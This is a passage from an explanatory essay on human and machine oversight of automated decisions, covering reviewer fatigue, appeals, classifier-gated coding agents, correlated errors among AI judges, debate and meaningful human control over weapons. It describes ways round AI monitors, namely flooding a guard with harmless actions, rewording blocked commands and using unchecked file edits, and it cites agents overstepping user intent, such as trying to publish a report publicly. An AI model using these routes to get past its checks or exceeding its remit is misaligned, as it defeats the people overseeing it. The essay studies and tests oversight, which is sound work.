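At a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions. Escalating the other 45 would catch a few that the guard had wrongly allowed, but it would tire the reviewer so much that the total number of dangerous actions getting through would rise.

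An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. An online gang could similarly flood moderators with borderline jokes before posting a real threat.

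Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. As Turan acknowledges, it is unsurprising that too much escalation lowers safety in a model whose reviewer tires this fast. The exact percentages also depend on a small set of difficult actions and one person's view of which were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, it labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

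The idea comes from earlier research, as Turan acknowledges. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to account for how many cases it had already sent to a person. It could send a hard case to a fresh expert but decide a similar one itself later in the day. It was more accurate than methods that treat people as equally reliable all day, but its experts were simulated too. Drawing on psychological research, Zhang and colleagues modelled the experts' performance as improving during a short warm-up and then declining, and they assumed that a night's rest fully restores it.

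The best evidence from people so far is Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, in which testers refused the dangerous command less often when it came late in a session. But even when it came early, they refused it only about 17% of the time, so Turan's model is probably too optimistic about the first 25 reviews.

The order of cases matters as much as their number. In Turan's model, a review can only weaken the ones that come after it, so if reviewers took the most dangerous cases first, adding harmless ones at the end of the day would do no damage. A company reviewing bans can sort its queue this way, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer immediately. Delay also does harm in moderation, because a harmful post does most of its damage while people are still reading it. Lykouris and Weng therefore suggest escalating a post only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it causes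 for other posts, so the threshold rises as the queue grows.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Complaints can reveal errors that the machine made with complete confidence, because they come from people with information the machine lacks. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress looks for problems itself, for example by holding hearings and reading documents. In "fire alarms", it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report problems. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises the case for alarms. They take little work from Congress because others do the watching, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better. A legislature that seems to be ignoring its agencies may therefore be supervising them quite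 well.

Random sampling works like a police patrol, and the right to contest a decision works like a fire alarm. In the earlier example of player bans, about 1 in 13 review requests came from an innocent player, while only 1 in 100 bans was wrongful. Requests have this advantage over random sampling only because innocent players complain more often than cheats. If 40% of both groups complained, reviewers would receive 1,200 requests a day, and only 1% would concern a wrongful ban, the same share as in a random sample. A company that makes complaining easier should therefore expect to lose some of this advantage, unless it can quickly dismiss bad complaints by checking them against its logs.

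People rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. Cameron and Gordon describe the economist Canice Prendergast's analysis of this problem and compare it to grading, where students protest when marks are too low but not when they are too high. If the company judges its machine by the number of successful appeals, it can improve the figure by removing fewer messages, and nobody will appeal against the abuse that stays up. The company needs reports from the people who receive abusive messages as well as appeals from those who send them.

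Some people complain too much. Cameron and Gordon also discuss research on judges whose dissents alert a higher court to a bad ruling. If a judge with extreme views dissents too often, the higher court may stop paying attention. Moderators could likewise stop paying attention to players who organise mass reports against a rival, and might then ignore a real threat against one of those players. The company could give less weight to people whose past reports were usually wrong, but it should still look at their most serious accusations.

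Errors are hardest to find when their victims stay silent. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. A young child may not understand the appeal form, and someone who depends on a benefit may be afraid to annoy the office that pays it. A child being groomed by an adult may think of that adult as a friend and see nothing to report. If the filter also rates the conversation as harmless with high confidence, and no severity rule covers it, none of the three triggers will send it to a reviewer.

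## Can other machines or specialists do the reviewing?

In delegated review, another machine or a team of specialists checks the decisions, and the person with the veto oversees the checkers. A second machine could check all of the day's million decisions, including the grooming conversation that escalation misses. But a machine's check doesn't count as human intervention under Article 22, however accurate it is, so a company that delegates review to a machine still needs people to hear from those who contest a decision.

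### A classifier that answers the permission prompts

Claude Code's auto mode delegates the user's veto to a second AI model, the classifier, which decides whether each command may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, because programmers can review and undo such edits later. The classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and work that the agent hands to other agents.

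The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier therefore lacks some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

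By default, the classifier blocks actions that destroy data, send it to outsiders, weaken security or go beyond what the user asked for. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server, the classifier should stop it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic reports that the classifier also blocked an agent inside the company that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

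After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Isolated false alarms should rarely cause a pause. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Repeated blocks more often mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, or the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

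The user then has to judge a case the classifier has already flagged as suspicious. That warning might make people more careful than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. But it comes after a long stretch with nothing to check, and a user who assumes it is a false alarm can restore auto mode with one approval.

### Field results and harder tests

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all the sessions for review, and the users had allowed the company to analyse their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

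Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer tasks. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. If the grading model tends to overlook the same dangers as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm the classifier let through.

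Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept a second set secret. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

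Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hostile web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without that protection, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, academic researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps. They gave the agent 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these tasks differ from ordinary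 use, and they ran the test months before Apollo's findings led to improvements. Still, the test exposed a way around the classifier, because an agent can often use a file edit to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command.

Anthropic compares auto mode with a typical user clicking through prompts. It doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

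### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, a second one with the same miss rate seems to reduce the total to 1%. That is true only if the two miss errors independently. If each misses a share *m* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this gives 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. Of the online world's 10,000 daily errors, one reviewer would miss 1,000, two independent reviewers would both miss 100, and two with correlated misses would both miss 550. The second reviewer would still help, but would miss more than half of the errors the first one missed.

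Language models from different companies often learn from similar text and undergo similar training, which is a reason to expect their mistakes to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

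The same overlap distorts a model's judgment of other models. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade answers without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

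Later research suggests that the problem persists in much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, a second judge of this kind would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

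Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by prompting each of five smaller models in two different ways. Those ten had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This equivalent number indicates how far to trust the judges' average, but it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

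Buying a checker from another company may therefore help less than expected. In these tests, errors by strong models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Google models. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but a reviewer that makes different errors is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the weaker judges.

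Using a different kind of machine doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of this overlap may reflect cases on which human raters also disagreed.

### Must both approve, or is one enough?

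A company with two reviewers has to decide what happens when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed this choice for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve a project by itself.

Suppose that each reviewer in the online world catches 90% of wrong decisions and refuses 1% of right ones, and that they err independently. The daily results would be:

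| | Wrong decisions approved | Right decisions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 100 | about 19,700 |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 1,900 | 99 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 280 | about 295 |

Requiring both approvals prevents 900 wrong approvals but adds about 9,800 wrong refusals. A wrong approval must do at least 11 times as much harm as a wrong refusal for this to be better than using one reviewer. If the ratio is lower, letting either reviewer approve does less harm. A company could therefore require both approvals for messages from adult strangers to children and accept either one for jokes between friends.

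The three-person committee lets through fewer wrong decisions and refuses fewer right ones than a single reviewer, but only because its members err independently. It also costs three times as much. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, included such costs when they worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. Correlated errors weaken all these arrangements. With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers would let through 550 wrong decisions if both had to approve, and would refuse about 5,000 right ones if either could approve alone.

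Auto mode puts two approvals in parallel. In its first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. Anything it clears goes ahead. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, in which the same model reasons carefully and can still allow the action. Anthropic measured what the second stage changed:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
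| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and more than doubled the misses, as the theory predicts. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because frequent interruptions would drive users to switch off the checks. The sample included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

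Retries are also a form of parallel approval, since the agent needs only one attempt to succeed. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each rewording independently, an agent that tries three versions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The limit of three blocks in a row is therefore a safeguard, but not a strict one. In practice the classifier will probably judge similar attempts similarly, which lowers the chance.

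### Helping a weaker judge

Delegated review gets harder when the system under review is more capable than its reviewer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped pointing out a flaw in a false argument would be easier than defending the argument. In a dispute over a ban, one system might cite the logs that suggest cheating, while the other notes that someone logged in from a different device that evening. A moderator with five minutes could then concentrate on the evidence in dispute.

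*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that debate also helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information, which is closer to the case of a reviewer who has the whole file but can't follow it.

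A dishonest debater can also win by splitting a false claim into so many steps that its honest opponent can't find the bad one in reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win without vastly more computation than its opponent. The proof depends on assumptions about how stable the arguments are, so it doesn't establish that real debates would work this way. Debate also can't expose a flaw that neither debater notices, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same flaws.

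A judge can get evidence of what an action would do instead of arguments about it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A separate model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. A standard command for clearing temporary files might delete only those files in one project but the entire source code in another, and a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

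Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote important files. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but used a harmless tool.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
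| The same, plus a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The report gave the model the evidence it needed to tell dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. Without that evidence, the model could be safe only by blocking most of the harmless ones too. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's own classifier with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both checks ran on the same OpenAI model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the method but doesn't measure the classifier that Anthropic deploys.

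A weaker reviewing model benefited less. The report cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3% of tasks. A reviewer therefore still needs the ability to understand the evidence it is given. Some effects are also hard to test in a trial run. A message can't be recalled once it has left the computer, so Caper blocks network access during the trial. A malicious tool might also detect the trial and avoid doing harm until it is over.

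Weaker models can also help to train stronger ones. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker models that had already been trained for the task. The weaker models were right 79.2% of the time, and the strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. The strong models improved most when the weaker models made different mistakes from theirs, which is another reason to prefer a reviewer that doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

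### What specialist teams can add

Specialists may notice things that every available model misses, but they are slow and expensive. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve or block a command, and its model cost about $0.019 per coding task. The table is based on the assumptions that a moderation check costs roughly the same, and that a specialist earns €60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a case.

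| | Second model | 20 general reviewers | 20 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | about 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Cost per case | about €0.02 | €0.20 | €20 |
| Cases a day | 1,000,000 | 14,400 | 360 |

Having specialists check every decision would cost €20 million a day, a thousand times as much as using the second model. Their time is better spent on the most serious cases, or on finding weaknesses in the machine that does the routine checking. Apollo's staff spent two weeks finding such weaknesses for Claude Code, and their work led to changes that affect every later check of users' commands.

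Specialists may not be independent of the AI they review or the company that pays them. Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Experts should therefore reach their own verdict before they learn the machine's, though early verdicts alone gave radiologists little protection. A company that hires its own testers can also choose what they examine and whether to publish the results. Apollo kept its attacks secret, which prevented one form of company influence because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to pass them. A team that reports to a regulator, or has a contract that guarantees publication, would be harder to influence, though it would probably get less access and work more slowly.

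### Who reviews the reviewer?

People can oversee a reviewing machine without repeating its work. They can settle its disagreements with the machine that makes the decisions, and audit a small part of what the two agree on. They can't check every review, because people who can't check a million decisions can't check a million reviews either. Adding a third machine to check the second doesn't solve this, since someone would then have to check the third.

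Suppose a second model reviews every decision in the online world and flags 83% of the errors and 0.4% of the right decisions, the same rates as auto mode in Anthropic's tests on real actions. It would flag about 12,260 decisions a day, 8,300 of them wrong. The 20 human reviewers could spend half a minute on each, using 102 of their 120 hours. If they catch 60% of the errors among these and wrongly refuse 1% of the right decisions, about 5,060 errors remain at the end of the day, compared with about 7,700 when they reviewed the machine's least certain decisions.

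Always following the second model would leave 5,660 errors, so adding people reduces errors by only 600. If their catch rate fell below about 53%, they would increase errors instead. The company should measure that rate before assuming that a human tiebreaker helps. It might do better to follow the second model on routine messages and give people more time for bans and threats.

The two machines would still agree on 1,700 wrong decisions. With their remaining 18 hours, the reviewers could audit about 214 agreed decisions a day at five minutes each, and would find one of those errors roughly every three days. Seeding the cases with known errors would reveal much faster which kinds of errors both checkers miss. With 400 seeded errors and two checkers that each miss 10%, both would miss about four of the same errors if their misses were independent, and about 22 if their misses had a correlation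 of 0.5. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

People have to build that trusted set, ideally with several of them judging each case separately and taking as long as they need. Because the set is a sample, it doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. But the company has to keep adding new kinds of cases, such as successful appeals and the specialists' discoveries, and keep them out of the machines' training data. The chain of reviewers checking other reviewers can then end with people who have checked a few thousand cases properly.

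This works only where people can recognise the right answer if they have enough time. They usually can with a threat or a wrongful ban, but perhaps not with a long program written by a system more skilled than any of them. In that case they would have to rely on a chain of machines, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled such chains using results from games between stronger and weaker models. They considered a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

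## Does meaningful human control require judging each case?

If a second model checks the online world's million daily decisions and 20 people settle the disagreements, no human sees most players' cases. Whether people still control such a system depends on what "control" means. Much of the thinking on this comes from a debate about weapons, where "meaningful human control" began as a demand that a person judge every attack.

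### A phrase from the debate about weapons

In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, contrasted this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence note. In the note, the ministry discussed unmanned aircraft that search an area and report possible targets to a supervisor. It called letting such an aircraft fire without asking anyone "only a small technical step", and considered this legal if the software could apply the rules of war.

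The campaigners thought the promise meant little without a standard, so they proposed one. Under it, the operator must know what is in the target area, why the system suggested the target and what the weapon will do there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A weapon that fires unless a supervisor objects would fail this standard, however alert the supervisor was.

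Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack can include several targets, so even this strict standard doesn't require a separate decision about each target. But control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for fresh thought about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, even if someone set the limits of the mission in advance. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the group argued that no formula can fix where that point lies, so someone has to make a moral judgement about each attack.

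As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that people were leaving out "over individual attacks", so the control might apply to a whole weapon system or only to some of its functions. Human Rights Watch (2016) kept the strict meaning and wanted people to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". A moderation company could exploit the same ambiguity, because a manager who approved the machine last year and a moderator who clicks through its bans today could both say that it is under human control.

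Some weapons in use in 2013, including ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, already fired without a decision about each target. Their defenders argued that an operator can use such a gun lawfully if they understand the sensor and control where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 complained that British doctrine didn't specify how tight those limits had to be. In doing so, it allowed that control over time and place might be enough in a simple setting, such as open water, where few civilians are near the ship.

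### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the first detailed philosophical account of meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. People with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to act on it. Brainwashed people respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how its users decide, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control from this.

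They call the first condition tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If the facts had been different in a way those people care about, the system would have acted differently. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and did very well, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a chat filter that blocks the word "shoot" may be right most of the time even though it detects the word rather than threats.

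The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. That person need not be present when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the online world's engineers know that the machine gets 5% of decisions wrong in a minority language, but assume that moderators deal with this. The moderators accept that they must answer for mistakes, but believe the machine is 99% accurate in every language. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they are all competent and well-meaning.

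Neither condition requires a perfect machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for reliability, which will be higher for some decisions than for others. The conditions also don't guarantee good decisions. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers because it brings a military advantage. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, and the commander is to blame for an unlawful attack.

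### What an overseer needs

A theory about responsibility can identify whom to blame without preventing any harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore started from the aim of reducing risk, and worked out the four conditions that the European Data Protection Supervisor later used:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
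- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk, and about which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer can fail the condition of self-control without any flaw of character, for example if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A moderator who sees one error every four hours may be in the same position.

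Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so that effectiveness equals "Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If so, a reviewer can't fairly be blamed for missing errors they were never in a position to catch. Blaming them anyway would make them a moral crumple zone.

Reviewers seem to sense when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling less involved doesn't make someone less responsible, but tracing requires a person who recognises that they are answerable, and a reviewer with a nominal choice may stop seeing themselves as answerable.

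### Is approving every case enough, or even necessary?

Approving every case satisfies neither account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which a person presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. That person is in the loop and could stop the process, but doesn't know enough to control it. Cigna's doctors signed every denial and could have stopped any of them, but at 1.2 seconds each they couldn't learn enough about a case to judge it. The people who had decided which treatments went on the company's list had far more control over the denials.

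Writers on weapons disagree about whether case-by-case approval is necessary. Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow careful procedures, such as NATO's, for choosing targets and weapons. In his view, they will then use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they use it anywhere else, they are clearly to blame.

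Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that procedures are enough. A commander would have to know how the weapon performs where it is used, whether civilians might be there, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over. Commanders may not understand all this even if they are ordered to.

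Sterz and colleagues don't require case-by-case approval either. They count reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's settings as oversight. They suggest that for software that assesses university applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.

On both accounts, much depends on whether someone can foresee the facts that ought to change a decision. The features that make a message spam change little from day to day, so a person can approve a spam rule in advance and let the machine apply it. Other decisions depend on facts specific to one case, such as children having just entered a building or a younger brother having borrowed an account. A rule can include a check for such facts, and if the machine finds them reliably, it satisfies the tracking condition without a reviewer. Otherwise, a person has to look for them, or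 the operator should not automate the decision.

This makes case-by-case judgement a remedy for machines that track badly, so it is needed less as they improve. Article 36 would not accept that for weapons. It holds that the laws of war depend on people who are free to break them and choose not to, so something is lost if a machine decides, even correctly. Defenders of a human hearing argue similarly about bans and loans. The disagreement is about whether people should make some decisions themselves, however well a machine would make them, and tracking and tracing can't settle that.

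Reviewers also have duties before the first case arrives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and that designers must make this check possible. A moderator with a quota of 120 cases an hour can often tell on the first day that proper review is impossible. If the moderator reports this and the company keeps the quota, responsibility for the missed errors traces back to whoever set the quota.

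### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly approved it for wide use after staff checked several hundred of its choices and found about 90% correct. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

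The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine every target independently.

If the officers were right, the 20-second check almost completely failed the condition of epistemic access. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and a check on a target's sex could catch only the women among them. A man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone would pass the check.

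The number of targets doesn't explain the haste. Reviewing the entire list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per target, or 18,500 hours at half an hour per target. A hundred officers working six hours a day could complete the longer review in about a month. An army at war may not want to wait that long, but someone with more authority than the reviewing officer chose the faster pace.

The same is true of the sample. Careful review of several hundred cases is a sound way to measure an error rate, and whoever read the result and approved the system knew more about its reliability than anyone who later looked at a single name. If anyone is responsible for the wrongly marked people, it is first those who decided that 90% was good enough. The sample can't justify their decision, but it makes it hard for them to say they didn't know about the errors.

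### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, gives a slightly different account, in which an Anthropic chatbot helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day.

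A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many officers shared the work and when they started. Fifty officers working 12 hours each would have had 36 minutes per target, and officers could have approved many of the targets before the war began. The pace is a reason to ask for the records, but it isn't evidence about how well people reviewed each strike.

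One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and said he did not know what role, if any, the company's model had in the strike.

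The statement "a human makes the final decision" establishes that someone was present, but leaves out what that person knew and had time to check. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike, a careful reviewer of the old file might have approved it too. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to move human judgement to an earlier stage, where there is more time, because a list of targets can be correct when someone approves it and wrong when the missiles arrive. Somebody or something still has to check that the important facts haven't changed.

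### What the UN talks dropped

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, they assigned a group of experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported it a year later.

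In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of talks, according to IANS. They removed requirements that people review targets identified by AI before an attack and that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. The final text also no longer refers to explainability or traceability. It still says that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with international law.

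The deletions match the philosophers' distinctions well. Review of targets is the case-by-case veto, and a government could defend removing it by arguing that people can control a weapon in other ways. But predictability and reliability are close to what tracking requires, and without traceability it is much harder to find the person whom tracing requires. If a text that still refers to "human control" drops all three, it removes most of the ways to tell whether a weapon is under human control.

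The convention's review conference in November did not restore them. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as disappointing. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

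Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was cut in the last hours. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the published outcome fits this account. The United States is also rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It had not released the new version by late September.

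### Refusing a rule instead of a case

Welfare offices faced a version of this problem long before armies did. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron pointed out that under US law, agencies must let the public comment on new rules, and people can get a hearing when an agency applies a rule to them. Software weakens both protections. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change it by mistake, without public notice, and the caseworkers who see the results can't tell which rule produced them. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

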